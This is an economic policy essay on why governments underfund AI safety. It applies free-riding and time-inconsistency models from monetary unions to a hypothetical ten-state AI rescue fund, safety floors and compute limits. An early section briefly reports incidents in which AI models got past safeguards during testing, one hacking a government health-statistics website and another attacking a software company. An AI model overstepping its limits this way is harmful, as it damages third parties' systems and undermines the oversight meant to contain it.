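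But a government with nobody to rely on would also protect its own hospitals and banks first. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The split would be better evidence if we could compare it with the split in a country that expected no help from abroad, but no such country is available.

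### Doubt about the danger

A government that thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely has little reason to pay for preventing one, whatever other governments do. If doubt about the risk explains the low budgets, spending should rise once the danger becomes more visible.

Funding did rise in Britain, after a year in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In one case, an OpenAI model got past its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, the kind of spillover the ten states worry about. The budget also provides £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). In Washington, Obernolte cited an OpenAI model's attack on the software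 company Hugging Face when he argued for a larger budget.

This suggests that doubt had been holding spending down, but it doesn't rule out free-riding, because a free-rider also spends more when it becomes more worried. If the value of a unit of safety in the ten-state model doubles from 1 to 2, each state acting alone doubles its spending from 1 to 2. The spending per state that would be best for the group also doubles, from 10 to 20, so each state's shortfall grows from 9 units to 18 even though every budget has risen.

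To tell free-riding from doubt about the danger, one would have to compare governments that agree about the danger but bear different shares of the harm. Those bearing a smaller share should spend less if they are free-riding, whereas doubt alone would produce no difference in spending.

### Limits on hiring

Money may also be hard to spend well. The British institute's staff, except for senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the American centre also has difficulty attracting experts in testing.

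This is only a partial explanation. If all of the British institute's roughly 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its annual budget, so most of the budget must go to other things, such as computing and grants. A low pay ceiling is also partly a decision about money. Kratsios said that recruiting such people for a few years of public service requires resources.

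Grants avoid the hiring problem because the researchers already work elsewhere, and the Alignment Project had plenty of applicants. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that got nothing would have cost about £18 million more. Money was the constraint if the reviewers thought those proposals were good and the fund had run out, but a bigger fund would have achieved little if they found them weak.

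The institute's accounts could give a similar clue. DSIT warns that its figures are only a guide, and it plans to take money from programmes that underspend. If the institute regularly underspent, it would probably be growing as fast as it could. If it spent its whole budget and still turned down good work, it would be short of funds, though not necessarily because of other countries' spending.

### Why the largest member pays so little

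The American figure does not fit Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction that the largest member of an alliance pays the most. The United States has a far bigger economy than Britain and most of the leading AI developers, yet its centre gets about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Lack of money does not explain the small budget, because Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a pledge worth 500 times the centre's annual budget, though the two sums may cover different periods.

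The United States may be free-riding on Britain. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. When the companies fix these flaws, Americans benefit from tests that British taxpayers paid for. The two bodies have also agreed to share research and testing. If so, the larger ally is free-riding on the smaller one, the reverse of what happened in NATO.

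Politics explains the low figure at least as well as free-riding does. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June the White House stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. A government that only wanted others to pay would gain nothing by withholding reports it had already paid for.

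Olson and Zeckhauser define a large member by the value it places on the common good. The present administration may place a low value on AI safety, which would make the United States a small member in their sense and reconcile its low budget with the theory. But this explanation requires evidence of the low value other than the budget itself, because otherwise no budget could contradict the theory.

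American companies' spending changes the comparison more. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is worth about $7.5 million, three-quarters of what the American centre gets in a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their own teams working on safety controls. The New York Times gives no sums for these teams, but they could easily cost more than either government's institute. If they count as part of the American contribution, the United States may well pay the most after all.

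It is doubtful whether companies' safety budgets should count toward a country's spending. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory concerns governments, which weigh the cost of protection against its value to the whole country, whereas a company weighs it against its own profits and reputation. A government that leaves safety to its companies will therefore get only as much as suits those companies. The British institute has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined, so the companies' own work does not replace outside testing.

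A government can also contribute to safety without spending much. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed the release of GPT-5.6. Such orders cost the government little because the developer bears most of the loss, and only a government with authority over the developer can issue them. The United States could therefore do a great deal for shared safety on $10 million a year if good tests informed its orders. In Transformer's account, the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision about Mythos and Fable.

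## Why does a common body that cannot keep its word make members careless?

A government may also spend little on safety because it expects the common body to rescue it. Economists have analysed this problem most closely for monetary unions, whose members share a currency and a central bank. There, a government may borrow too much because it expects the central bank to rescue it with inflation, which reduces the real value of its debt.

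### How debt leads to inflation

Chari and Kehoe describe a union of I identical countries over two periods. In the first period, each government borrows from lenders outside the union so that its residents can consume more than the country produces. In the second period, the central bank chooses one inflation rate for the union, and the governments repay. Each government owes a fixed sum of money, so higher prices make repayment cheaper in terms of goods. But higher inflation also disrupts the economy and reduces output.

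Let π be the price level in the second period relative to the first, so that 1.1 means 10 percent inflation. A country produces ω in the first period and y(π) in the second. If it promises to repay a sum x, the repayment costs it x/π in goods. Its residents therefore consume

c₀ = ω + b in the first period, and

c₁ = y(π) − x/π in the second,

where b is the amount the lenders hand over. The government maximises U(c₀) + βU(c₁). Here U is the welfare that residents get from consumption, and β is the weight of the second period relative to the first. An extra unit of consumption is worth less to people who already consume a lot, so a country wants to spread its consumption evenly. It produces less in the first period than in the second, which gives it a reason to borrow.

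The central bank wants what is best for the residents of all the countries and gives each country equal weight. Without commitment, it chooses inflation after the governments and lenders have signed their contracts. A little more inflation then saves each country x/π² in repayments and costs it −y′(π) in output, where y′ is the slope of y. The bank raises inflation until the two are equal:

−y′(π) = x/π².

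The bank chooses more inflation when the governments owe more. Like the government that builds levees on the flood plain, the bank has good intentions, as Kehoe stressed to Clement in the Minneapolis Fed article *Ties that Bind* (2004).

The lenders can predict the inflation. They lend as long as they break even, so competition between them gives b = βx/π. In the 2002 version of their other paper on monetary unions, Kehoe and Chari write this as a bond price of β/π. If lenders expect more inflation, they pay less for the same promise, which means they charge a higher interest rate. Because the countries share a currency, the rate rises for all of them, whichever country's debt caused the inflation. The union saves nothing by inflating, since the interest rate already includes the expected inflation, but it still loses the output.

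### How much of the cost a borrower ignores

Suppose one government promises to repay one more unit of money. If inflation stayed the same, it would receive β/π more now and give up 1/π in goods later. But inflation rises slightly, by ∂π/∂xᵢ. In the second period this makes no difference at the margin, because the bank has already balanced cheaper repayment against lost output. In the first period it does matter, because lenders now pay less for all the debt the country is issuing. The government borrows until its gains and losses cancel out. After dividing by β/π, its condition is

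U′(c₀) − U′(c₁) − (x/π) U′(c₀) ∂π/∂xᵢ = 0,

where U′ is the value of one more unit of consumption. The last term is the country's own loss from more expensive credit. Each of the other I − 1 countries suffers the same loss. If the governments chose their debts together, they would count it I times:

U′(c₀) − U′(c₁) − I (x/π) U′(c₀) ∂π/∂xᵢ = 0.

In a union of I members, a government acting alone therefore ignores a share (I − 1)/I of the cost of the extra inflation. That share is half in a union of two and 90 percent in a union of ten.

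The bank's condition also shows how strongly inflation responds to one country's debt:

∂π/∂xᵢ = (1/I) × 1/(2x/π − π²y″).

This is positive because y″ is negative when output falls faster and faster as inflation rises. The factor 1/I appears because the bank looks at the average country, and one country's debt moves the average by only 1/I as much.

Equation (9) of Chari and Kehoe's 2004 working paper has a plus sign before the last term of the first condition, and the left side of equation (10) has the same error. The plus sign can't be right, because it would mean that more expensive credit is a reason to borrow more. With the printed signs, two countries choosing their debts together would behave as if inflation did them no harm. The printed formula for ∂π/∂xᵢ also has a term that should drop out. The paper's conclusions still hold, because they depend on one country's debt raising inflation,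 which it does with or without these errors.

Suppose ten countries each produce 80 units in the first period and 120 − 50(π − 1)² in the second. Welfare is the logarithm of consumption, and β is 1, so lenders charge only for expected inflation. If each government borrows as it likes, inflation is 16.2 percent. A government that then promises to repay one more unit of money gets about 0.86 units for it. Its promise raises inflation by about 0.06 percentage points, so each of the ten countries gets about 0.009 units less for the debt it is already selling. Together they lose 0.094 units, but the borrower considers only its own 0.009.

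### What debt limits achieve

In the first of three propositions, Chari and Kehoe prove that, without commitment, the countries are better off choosing their debts together than separately. Governments that decide together could still pick the debts they would have chosen separately, but they pick lower ones because they count the cost to all the countries.

The second proposition is that a debt limit can achieve the same result without joint decisions. If no country may borrow more than the cooperative amount, each borrows exactly that amount. Each would still like to borrow more, because it ignores most of the harm this does to the others.

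In the third proposition, the bank can commit. It announces the inflation rate before anyone borrows, and no amount of debt can change it. The term for the extra inflation disappears from both conditions, so a government acting alone borrows as much as it would under cooperation. A debt limit then makes no difference at best, and it makes countries worse off if it keeps them below the amount they would have chosen.

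The table shows all of these cases for the ten countries in the example. Its last column gives the consumption level that would leave residents equally well off if it were the same in both periods.

| Case | Borrowing per country | Inflation | Consumption in periods 1 and 2 | Equivalent steady consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, no limit | 18.8 | 16.2% | 98.8 and 99.9 | 99.34 |
| No commitment, cooperation or a debt limit | 14.7 | 13.0% | 94.7 and 104.5 | 99.46 |
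| Commitment, no limit | 20.0 | 0% | 100 and 100 | 100.00 |
| Commitment, with the same debt limit | 14.7 | 0% | 94.7 and 105.3 | 99.86 |

When the bank cannot commit, the limit recovers only about a sixth of what the countries lose from the lack of commitment. It removes only the part of the problem that comes from sharing a bank. Inflation is still 13 percent, the same as in a single country with its own central bank, because that bank would be just as tempted to reduce the debt once the government had issued it.

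The countries borrow the most when the bank can commit. This is reasonable, because they are poorer in the first period and their debts no longer lead to inflation. So high debt alone does not show that a country is free-riding.

*On the Need for Fiscal Constraints in a Monetary Union* (Kehoe and Chari, 1998) reached the main conclusion before the euro existed, and the Journal of Monetary Economics published a version in 2007. Chari told Clement that both sides of the European debate over debt limits had a point. Opponents of the limits had to believe that the central bank would keep its promise of stable prices, while the designers of the limits had doubted that a promise would be enough. Chari said a popular third position, letting governments borrow freely and also letting the bank respond to events as it saw fit, was "a recipe for disaster".

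Even a well-chosen limit tempts members to break it. In the example, a country held to 14.7 while the other nine comply would gain by borrowing more. Kehoe and Chari conclude that members' attempts to escape a limit are not evidence that it was badly designed. This is true, but members would also try to escape a limit that was too strict, so we cannot judge from their complaints whether the limit is right.

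### Why this differs from sharing a restaurant bill

Kehoe and Chari compare ordinary free-riding to a dinner at which everyone splits the bill equally. In a party of ten, a diner who orders another dish enjoys all of it and pays a tenth of the price. The shared central bank seems to create the same problem, because its members share the inflation as the diners share the bill.

But the comparison is flawed, because the central bank chooses inflation to suit the countries, whereas nobody adjusts the restaurant bill to suit the diners. At the bank's chosen rate, a little more inflation reduces repayments by as much as it reduces output. In the example, the extra 0.06 percentage points reduce each country's repayments and output by about 0.009 units each. If this were the only way one government's borrowing affected the others, the borrowing would do them no harm at the margin, and a government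 acting alone would borrow the cooperative amount.

Extra debt does harm because lenders look ahead. They expect it to bring more inflation, so they charge every country higher interest before the central bank has done anything. Kehoe and Chari show that if private decisions did not depend on expected inflation, this free-riding would disappear even though the countries shared a central bank. The time inconsistency would disappear too, because people would not have acted on expectations that the bank could later go against.

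A common body that keeps its word cannot stop direct free-riding, but it is a complete remedy in the monetary union.

### When a reputation is enough

A bank may keep its word without a law forcing it to if breaking it now would make people trust it less later. Kehoe and Chari note that their results with commitment carry over to a union that faces the same situation repeatedly, if the bank's reputation is valuable enough. In that case, debt limits are unnecessary and may do harm.

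Suppose that in the ten-country example lenders trust the bank, each country has borrowed 20 units, and the bank surprises everyone with 15 percent inflation. The inflation shrinks repayments and raises consumption in the second period from 100 to about 101.5. But if lenders never trust the bank again, every later round of borrowing and repayment ends as in the first row of the table, with welfare equivalent to steady consumption of 99.34 instead of 100. With these numbers, the bank does better by keeping its word if it gives each round at least 53 percent of the weight it gives the one before. Keeping its word may not be worthwhile if its leaders expect to be gone by the next round, or if debt is so large that the gain from a surprise is much greater than usual.

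It is hard to know in advance whether a reputation is strong enough to make a common body keep its word. Chari said in 2004 that the European Central Bank had not yet been tested, because members had kept their borrowing fairly low. If the debt limits were the reason, they had also prevented a test of how the bank would behave without them.

### The same problem in bank regulation and employment policy

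Kehoe and Chari extend the argument beyond government debt to commercial banks, which each country supervises while the central bank pays for their failures. Depositors have full insurance, so they do not care how risky their bank is. The owners keep the profits in a boom and can walk away in a recession, which makes risk attractive to them. Competition passes the profits from good years on to depositors as higher interest, and each bank takes as much risk as its supervisor allows.

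Suppose a successful project returns 2 for every unit invested, and a supervisor allows projects that succeed 70 percent of the time in a boom and 30 percent in a recession. Banks promise depositors 1.4, which is what they earn in a boom. In a recession they earn only 0.6, and the central bank prints money to cover the missing 0.8. If the supervisor also allows projects with success rates of 80 and 20 percent, banks promise 1.6 and earn 0.4 in a recession, so the central bank prints 1.2. The country saves on supervision, but the extra inflation harms everyone who uses the currency. Each government counts only the harm at home, so it supervises too little.

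In this case the central bank either pays or refuses, instead of making small adjustments to its policy. Kehoe and Chari assume that refusing would be so damaging that the bank always pays. Since the bank isn't balancing small gains against small losses, the extra inflation is a real loss to the other countries even if nobody there changes their behaviour. The problem is therefore more like the restaurant bill than the government debt problem, but it still exists only because the bank cannot commit to refusing. Common rules for supervision would reduce it.

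Their third application is employment policy. It builds on the best-known model of time inconsistency, by Kydland and Prescott and by Barro and Gordon, in which workers and employers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. The central bank can then lower unemployment by raising prices more than they expected, because labour becomes cheaper in real terms. But workers and employers foresee this and agree on higher wages, so the union gets inflation and no extra jobs. Kehoe and Chari add governments that can lower unemployment through costly labour reforms. Lower unemployment gives the bank less reason to inflate, so one country's reforms reduce inflation across the union. A government acting alone ignores the benefit to the others and reforms too little.

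In a made-up example, unemployment would be 10 percent without reforms, and unemployment, inflation and reform are treated as equally harmful. If the central bank could commit, governments would cut unemployment to 5 percent, and inflation would be zero. If it could not, unemployment and inflation would both be 4.8 percent with ten governments acting separately, and 3.3 percent if they acted together. Governments reform more when they can't trust the bank, because reform is their only protection against inflation. A rule requiring the level of reform they would choose together would recover about a quarter of the loss from the bank's lack of commitment. If the bank could commit, the same rule would require more reform than was worthwhile.

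In this model, inflation rises from 3.3 percent with one country to 4.8 percent with ten, and it stays below 5 percent however many join. Most of the increase comes from the first few members to join, because a government in a union of ten already ignores nine-tenths of its effect on inflation.

### What the result depends on

The assumption that all members are identical makes it easy to choose a limit, because one number suits everyone. In a real union, a limit that is right for a country with steady output may be much too strict for one with a good reason to borrow. *Coordination and Crisis in Monetary Unions* (Aguiar, Amador and colleagues, 2015) studies a union whose central bank cannot commit and whose members may default on their debts, and it too finds a case for debt ceilings. The 2014 version finds that a country with high debt can be better off in a union with some other indebted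 members than in one where all the others have low debt. With no other indebted members to help, the central bank would keep inflation low but would probably do less to stop lenders from panicking about that country.

The result also requires the bank to care equally about every country. If it favoured one member or cared about its own popularity, it would no longer set inflation so that the gains and losses cancel for the average country. One government's borrowing could then hurt the others directly, as well as through the lenders.

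Free-riding also occurs in a version of the model where governments borrow from their own residents instead of foreigners and repay them with taxes that discourage useful activity. Inflation reduces the debt and therefore the taxes, so the bank is tempted to inflate for a different reason. Kehoe and Chari's 2008 proof that debt limits work in this version requires that inflation not respond too strongly to any one country's debt.

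The debt model also leaves out surprises such as recessions and wars. In the model, the bank therefore loses nothing by fixing inflation in advance, and a government never has a sudden reason to borrow more than the limit allows. Clement points out that debt limits can take away a tool governments use to soften recessions. Uncertainty thus gives debt limits a drawback missing from the model, but it also gives the bank's commitment one, because a promise made in good times may suit bad times poorly.

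The case for limits also assumes that someone enforces them. That is a strange assumption for a union whose central bank cannot keep its promises, unless a separate institution does the enforcing. *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2020) studies a central government that may fail to punish local governments for breaking its borrowing rules. Local governments do not know how firm it is. The rules reduce their debts if its reputation is good, but make them borrow even more if it is poor. A central government with a poor reputation may still adopt strict rules to signal that it is firm. This weakens the case for limits where Chari and Kehoe's model makes it strongest. It also makes it harder to interpret von Hagen and Eichengreen's finding, cited in both papers, that 37 of 49 countries restrict borrowing by their states or provinces. Those countries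 may have found that limits work, or they may only have wanted to look firm.

The last assumption is that members affect one another only through the central bank. Kehoe and Chari make this assumption to separate the new problem from older ones. They also show that if countries are large enough for their borrowing to raise world interest rates, each one's debt makes credit more expensive for the others even when inflation is fixed. Cooperation then helps even if the bank always keeps its word, so the third proposition fails. Direct harm of this kind is the normal case for states that share the risk of AI accidents.

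## Does the monetary-union result hold for AI oversight?

The monetary-union result holds for part of the AI oversight problem. As in Chari and Kehoe's monetary union, a common body that keeps its commitments stops members from being careless in the hope of a rescue, but it doesn't stop the ten states from harming one another directly.

No published paper seems to apply the result to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding on others' safety investments and the lack of credible commitments as obstacles to cooperation, but it discusses promises made by the developers and states that would cooperate, not by a body that might rescue them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) also covers only the promises of developers. It models a race in which they can agree beforehand, at a small cost, to behave safely, and may face sanctions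 if they cheat. The example below is therefore only an illustration, with invented numbers that show how the logic works, not how large the effects would be.

### A rescue fund for ten states

Suppose each of the ten states relies on AI systems whose failure would damage its hospitals and power grid. Each starts with 2 units of exposure to such damage. It can spend s²/2 to cut this by s units, for instance by testing the systems or keeping older equipment running. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the failure is certain to happen. Each remaining unit of exposure then costs 1 to repair, or does harm of 2 if nobody repairs it.

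A state can prepare for repairs by keeping its own emergency staff and backup systems, which brings the total cost of repair to 1 per unit. If it has none when the accident happens, it can't get them in time, and only the common body can help.

First, suppose the common body cannot refuse to do repairs. No state keeps its own staff, because the body will do the repairs and the ten states will split the bill equally. Cutting exposure by one more unit saves the group 1 but saves the state making the cut only 0.1, so each state stops at s = 0.1. That leaves 1.9 units to repair in each state. Each state pays 1.9 in contributions and 0.005 for its own cuts, or 1.905 in total.

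Suppose the body has bound itself to refuse, and the states know it. Each state keeps its own staff and saves the full 1 for every unit it cuts, so it chooses s = 1. It pays 0.5 for the cuts and 1 for repairs, or 1.5 in total. The states could not do better even by making all their choices together.

The body would like to promise not to rescue states, but that promise is hard to keep. If a state has cut its exposure by only 0.1 and has no staff, refusing to rescue it leaves the state with harm of 3.8, while a rescue costs 1.9, so a body that gives equal weight to every state's welfare will pay for the rescue.

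The equal weight matters because the other nine states each pay 0.19 towards the rescue and get nothing for it. If they voted selfishly, they would refuse to pay, and a threat to refuse would be credible. They would want to pay only if each unit left unrepaired caused each of them a loss of more than 0.1, which is plausible for an accident that spreads through shared networks.

A safety floor gives the same gain without any commitment. If the treaty requires every state to cut its exposure by at least 1, each cuts it by exactly 1 and bears 1.5, even though the body still pays for all repairs. Any floor between 0.1 and 1.9 leaves the states better off than no floor.

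In the ten-country debt example, by contrast, a limit recovered only about a sixth of the loss, because a central bank with a single member would still be tempted to inflate. In the rescue example, the whole loss comes from splitting the bill, since a state that was the fund's only member would be paying for its own repairs. A floor can therefore remove all of the loss. This would change if companies made the decisions and expected their own governments to rescue them. Like the people who build on the flood plain, they would create a commitment problem even for a state on its own.

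The body's refusal to pay doesn't have to be certain either. A state without emergency staff loses 2 per unit if the body refuses and 0.1 if it pays, while keeping staff costs 1. Keeping staff is therefore worthwhile when the chance of refusal is above about 47 percent. All ten states then keep staff, as they would if refusal were certain, and none needs a rescue. If unrepaired damage were ten times as costly as repair, a 9 percent chance would be enough, though the body would also find it much harder to refuse.

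### When a safety floor does harm

If the body can commit, a floor of 1 changes nothing, because the states already choose 1. A floor of 1.5 would raise each state's cost from 1.5 to 1.625.

A uniform floor does more damage when the states differ. Suppose cutting exposure by s costs one state 4s²/2, four times what it costs the others, perhaps because it has few engineers. With commitment and no floor, that state cuts its exposure by 0.25 and pays 1.875 in total, including 1.75 for repairs. A floor of 1 forces it to spend 2 on cuts, and it still pays 1 for repairs, so its total rises to 3 while the other nine states gain nothing.

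If the body cannot commit, the same floor helps the nine ordinary states, whose costs fall from about 1.91 to 1.5 each. The tenth state's cost rises from 1.91 to 3. The group's total still falls from 19.1 to 16.5, so the nine could compensate the tenth and remain better off. But if three of the ten states had such high costs, the floor would raise the total from 19.3 to 19.5, and having no floor would be better, even with a body that never refuses anyone.

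A lower floor for the high-cost states would avoid this, but someone would have to find out which states really have high costs, and every state has a reason to say its costs are high.

### Harm that spreads before anyone can repair it

So far, the ten states have affected one another only through the common body, as in Kehoe and Chari's models. But AI accidents can also hurt third parties directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

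Suppose each unit of a state's remaining exposure also does 0.1 of direct harm to each of the other nine states before anyone can repair the damage. Cutting a unit would then save the group 1 in repairs and 0.9 in direct harm, so the best choice is s = 1.9. At that level, each state bears a total cost of 1.995, almost all of it from making the cuts.

Even when the body is bound to refuse, each state cuts only 1 unit, because it ignores the 0.9 that its neighbours would save. Each state then bears a total of 2.4: 0.5 for cuts, 1 for repairs and 0.9 in harm from the others. With neither commitment nor a floor, each state again cuts 0.1 units and bears 3.615.

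| Arrangement | Each state cuts | Cost per state without direct harm | Cost per state with direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commitment nor a floor | 0.1 | 1.905 | 3.615 |
| Commitment, no floor | 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Floor of 1, no commitment | 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Floor of 1.9, with or without commitment | 1.9 | 1.905 | 1.995 |

Commitment removes only the free-riding that comes from expecting a rescue, which accounts for three-quarters of the avoidable loss in this example. Direct free-riding accounts for the other quarter, so a floor is useful even when the body keeps its word, contrary to the result for the monetary union. A floor of 1.9 saves each state about 0.4. If there were no direct harm, the same floor would be a mistake because it would cancel everything the states gain from commitment.

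The case for adding a floor to commitment thus depends on how much harm crosses borders before anyone can stop it. If each unit harmed every neighbour by 0.01 instead of 0.1, commitment alone would recover 99 percent of the avoidable loss, and a floor would hardly be worth enforcing. Nobody seems to have measured this spillover for AI accidents, and it probably varies a lot between, say, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and an AI agent that breaks into computers around the world.

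### What a rescue would look like

Trout comes closest to describing this problem for AI, calling it "charity hazard", which means taking less care because the government is likely to help. Trout thinks the AI industry will face it if a disaster would be big enough to force an emergency response and the government sees the industry as too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. Trout considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, and the second increasingly likely.

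The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises a similar concern, that important sectors could come to depend on a few AI companies, which governments would then protect from failure. It also notes that the evidence is mixed on whether such protection makes companies take more risks.

For the ten states, a rescue could mean lending compute to a state whose data centres are out of action after an attack. The lenders could not use that compute themselves in the meantime. A state that counts on this help can save money by not buying spare machines. The common body could probably refuse to help if this only made some companies wait a few weeks, but not if hospitals needed the machines.

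A shared incident response team would be even harder to withhold, because an uncontained accident may reach the other nine states. Trout counts emergency containment and relief for victims as charity even when no company gets a bailout, because the company responsible has passed those costs on to the public. Cheap loans or generous government contracts after a disaster would have a similar effect.

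But helping the victims doesn't require sparing whoever caused the accident. Trout cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services but, on a brief look at the case, seem to have received little charity. In the ten-state example, the common body could repair all the damage and then charge each state 1 for every unit of its own exposure. Each state would cut 1 unit and bear 1.5, as if the body had refused to help. The body would only have to keep its promise to collect the money. This is easier than letting people suffer, although the body would still be tempted to cancel the debt of a state that has just had a disaster.

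Governments have often failed to charge according to risk. Trout notes that the American programme that backs terrorism insurance charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, in which they jointly cover the largest losses from an accident at any of their plants, in proportional shares, and pay only after it happens. This resembles the equal contributions in the ten-state example, and it did not lead the operators to police one another. They began to do that after Three Mile Island, when they also started to pay some premiums in advance. It is hard to tell from one case how much of the change was due to the premiums and how much to the alarm caused by the accident.

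Trout points out that a bailout is less likely after a disaster that turns the public against AI, so anyone who expects a severe backlash should worry less about charity hazard. This seems right for AI developers but is less convincing for states, because voters who want a company shut down may still want its victims rescued.

### Relaxing a rule does not always break a promise

A rescue can also be an exemption, like the one for the untested AI system in hospitals. Suppose the common body requires new data centres to have a safety device that costs 1 to install during construction and 5 to add later. Leaving it out does harm of 3 to the public. The rule is worth having, since 1 is less than 3. But if a company builds without the device, adding it would cost 5 and prevent harm of only 3, so the body grants an exemption. This is time inconsistency, because the body would never have announced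 such an exemption in advance.

Now suppose new tests show that the device prevents harm of only 0.5. The device is no longer worth 1, so the body should drop the rule for everyone. It would be doing so because of the test results, not because a company left it with no good choice. With the same information, it would have made the same decision before anyone built.

The test for an exception is whether the body would have been willing to write it into the rule at the start, knowing how members would react. Emergency compute after an earthquake would often pass, because no state can cause an earthquake in order to get help. A state that expects help may still keep too few backups, though.

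If the common body can only always refuse or always pay for rescues, it may choose to pay both before and after an accident, even an avoidable one. Suppose the states cannot hire their own emergency staff at any price because only the common body has people with the right skills. If it always refuses to help, each unit of exposure causes harm of 2, so the states remove both units at a cost of 2 each. This is worse than the 1.905 they bear if the body always pays. A floor or a charge for repairs would still be better than either policy.

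A company that wants an exemption will say that the rule has turned out to be too strict, and it may be right. But if the body relaxes the rule only for companies that went ahead and built, and not for those that have not built anything yet, it has probably given in to pressure.

Some flexibility is worth keeping in any case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make binding commitments may prevent recourse when the stakes are high. Similarly, a regulator with no legal way to relax a rule will have to enforce it even after everyone agrees that the rule was a mistake.

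### The Samaritan's dilemma and the soft budget constraint

Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (2025), a reprint of a 1975 essay, describes a helper who cannot bring herself to refuse. She gives money to a man in need, hoping that he will then work. He takes the money and doesn't work. She could stop giving until he does, but she would have to watch him go hungry in the meantime. She therefore keeps helping, so he has no reason to work.

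Buchanan distinguishes active and passive forms of the Samaritan's dilemma. In the active form, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the other person does. In the passive form, she prefers to help only if the other person doesn't work. The rescue fund is closer to the passive form, because a state with its own emergency staff doesn't need help. The ten-state example also has nine other states sharing the bill, so a state might be careless even if it disliked burdening the fund as a whole.

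According to ProMarket's account of the essay, Buchanan thought the Samaritan needed "strategic courage", the willingness to accept the pain of refusing help now so that the other person would make an effort later. He doubted that modern people had much of it, and thought that rules adopted unanimously could help people who lacked it.

The courage to refuse help is a poor remedy for AI accidents. A person who gets no money this month can look for work next month, so he can learn from the refusal without suffering much harm. A state that gets no help after a serious accident may lose many lives, and there may not be another such accident for decades, when other people will be in government.

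Choosing kinder people to run the common body would not help either. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* (2022) finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show the courage Buchanan wanted.

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses, so its budget doesn't really limit its spending. János Kornai introduced the term for state-owned firms in socialist economies. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews its use for market economies as well, and compares it with other commitment problems.

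This problem can arise without compassion, because money already spent can have the same effect. Suppose one of the ten states offers to host a joint testing centre that will supposedly cost 10 and be worth 12 to the group, but the state knows the real cost is 20. Once the fund has spent the first 10, it has a half-finished building worth nothing. Even a selfish fund would then pay another 10 to finish it, because the completed centre is worth 12. The group ends up spending 20 on something worth 12, while the host gets the jobs and bears only a tenth of the cost.

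A safety floor would not prevent this, because the host is spending too much. The fund would need a ceiling on what it pays for any one project, and it would have to enforce the ceiling even when the building was half finished.

### Damage that nobody can repair

The comparison with a monetary union is weakest for the AI disasters that worry people most. A central bank can always print more money to rescue a member, but a rescue fund can't help after a disaster that leaves nothing to save. If states understand this, they won't neglect safety in the hope of a rescue.

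Suppose half of each unit of exposure is beyond repair and directly harms only the state that has it, by 2 per unit. Each state then cuts its exposure by 1.05 instead of 0.1 without commitment, and by 1.5 instead of 1 with it. This halves the difference that commitment makes, from 0.9 to 0.45. If no damage could be repaired, every state would cut both units, whatever the common body had promised.

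However, an irreversible AI catastrophe would probably not stay in one country. If the harm of 2 per unit is split equally among the ten states, each counts only its own share of 0.2 and so cuts its exposure by only 0.2. Each then bears 3.62, compared with 2 if they all removed their exposure completely. Commitment makes no difference, because the common body cannot offer a rescue in any case, but a minimum cut of 2 would save each state 1.62. Irreversibility therefore weakens the analogy with the monetary union but not the case for limits, which has to rest on direct harm instead.

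It is uncertain how much of the risk from AI is of this kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that to show AI threatens humanity's existence, an argument about misaligned goals also needs premises about what the systems can do, what safeguards exist, and how large and permanent the damage would be. Many accidents, such as a break-in at a power company, would be expensive but repairable, and the rescue example applies to those.

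States can also be wrong about which kind of accident they face. If all ten expect a joint team to contain any dangerous system in time, each cuts its exposure by only 0.1. If the team then fails and the harm stays within each state, each bears 3.805, about twice what it expected. Believing in an impossible rescue can therefore still make states careless. The common body could reduce this danger by being honest about what its team cannot do, without having to refuse anyone help.

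Exemptions are a problem even when the damage would be permanent, because the oversight body grants them before the harm happens. A company can therefore count on an exemption even if it expects no rescue after a disaster. Reputation also offers less protection than in the monetary union, because after a permanent catastrophe there may be no later rounds in which the body would lose trust for breaking a promise. The body would have to earn its reputation by being strict about smaller risks, where an exemption usually looks harmless.

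## Do binding national limits on subsidies or compute help?

Binding national limits can make AI development safer, but some could make it more dangerous. In the ten-state rescue example, a safety floor worked well partly because each state had only one decision to make. Real developers also choose how to divide their computing power between safety and speed, and foreign rivals react to their choices.

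### Four limits and the ways round them

The ten states could limit each government's subsidies to its AI industry or the computing power each state may use. They could also set a minimum for safety spending, or require developers to reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety work.

| Limit | What it restrains | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy ceiling | Public money for AI companies | Cheap land or electricity, tax breaks, loan guarantees, overpriced public contracts |
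| Compute cap | Total computing power used for AI | Hidden data centres, machines rented abroad, algorithms that need fewer operations |
| Safety floor in money | Low spending on safety | Relabelling other work as safety, overpaying suppliers |
| Minimum share of compute for safety | The balance between safety and other uses | Relabelling research on capabilities, moving that research to a company outside the rule |

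A subsidy ceiling does little in a state whose companies can raise enough money privately, whereas a compute cap restrains those companies too.

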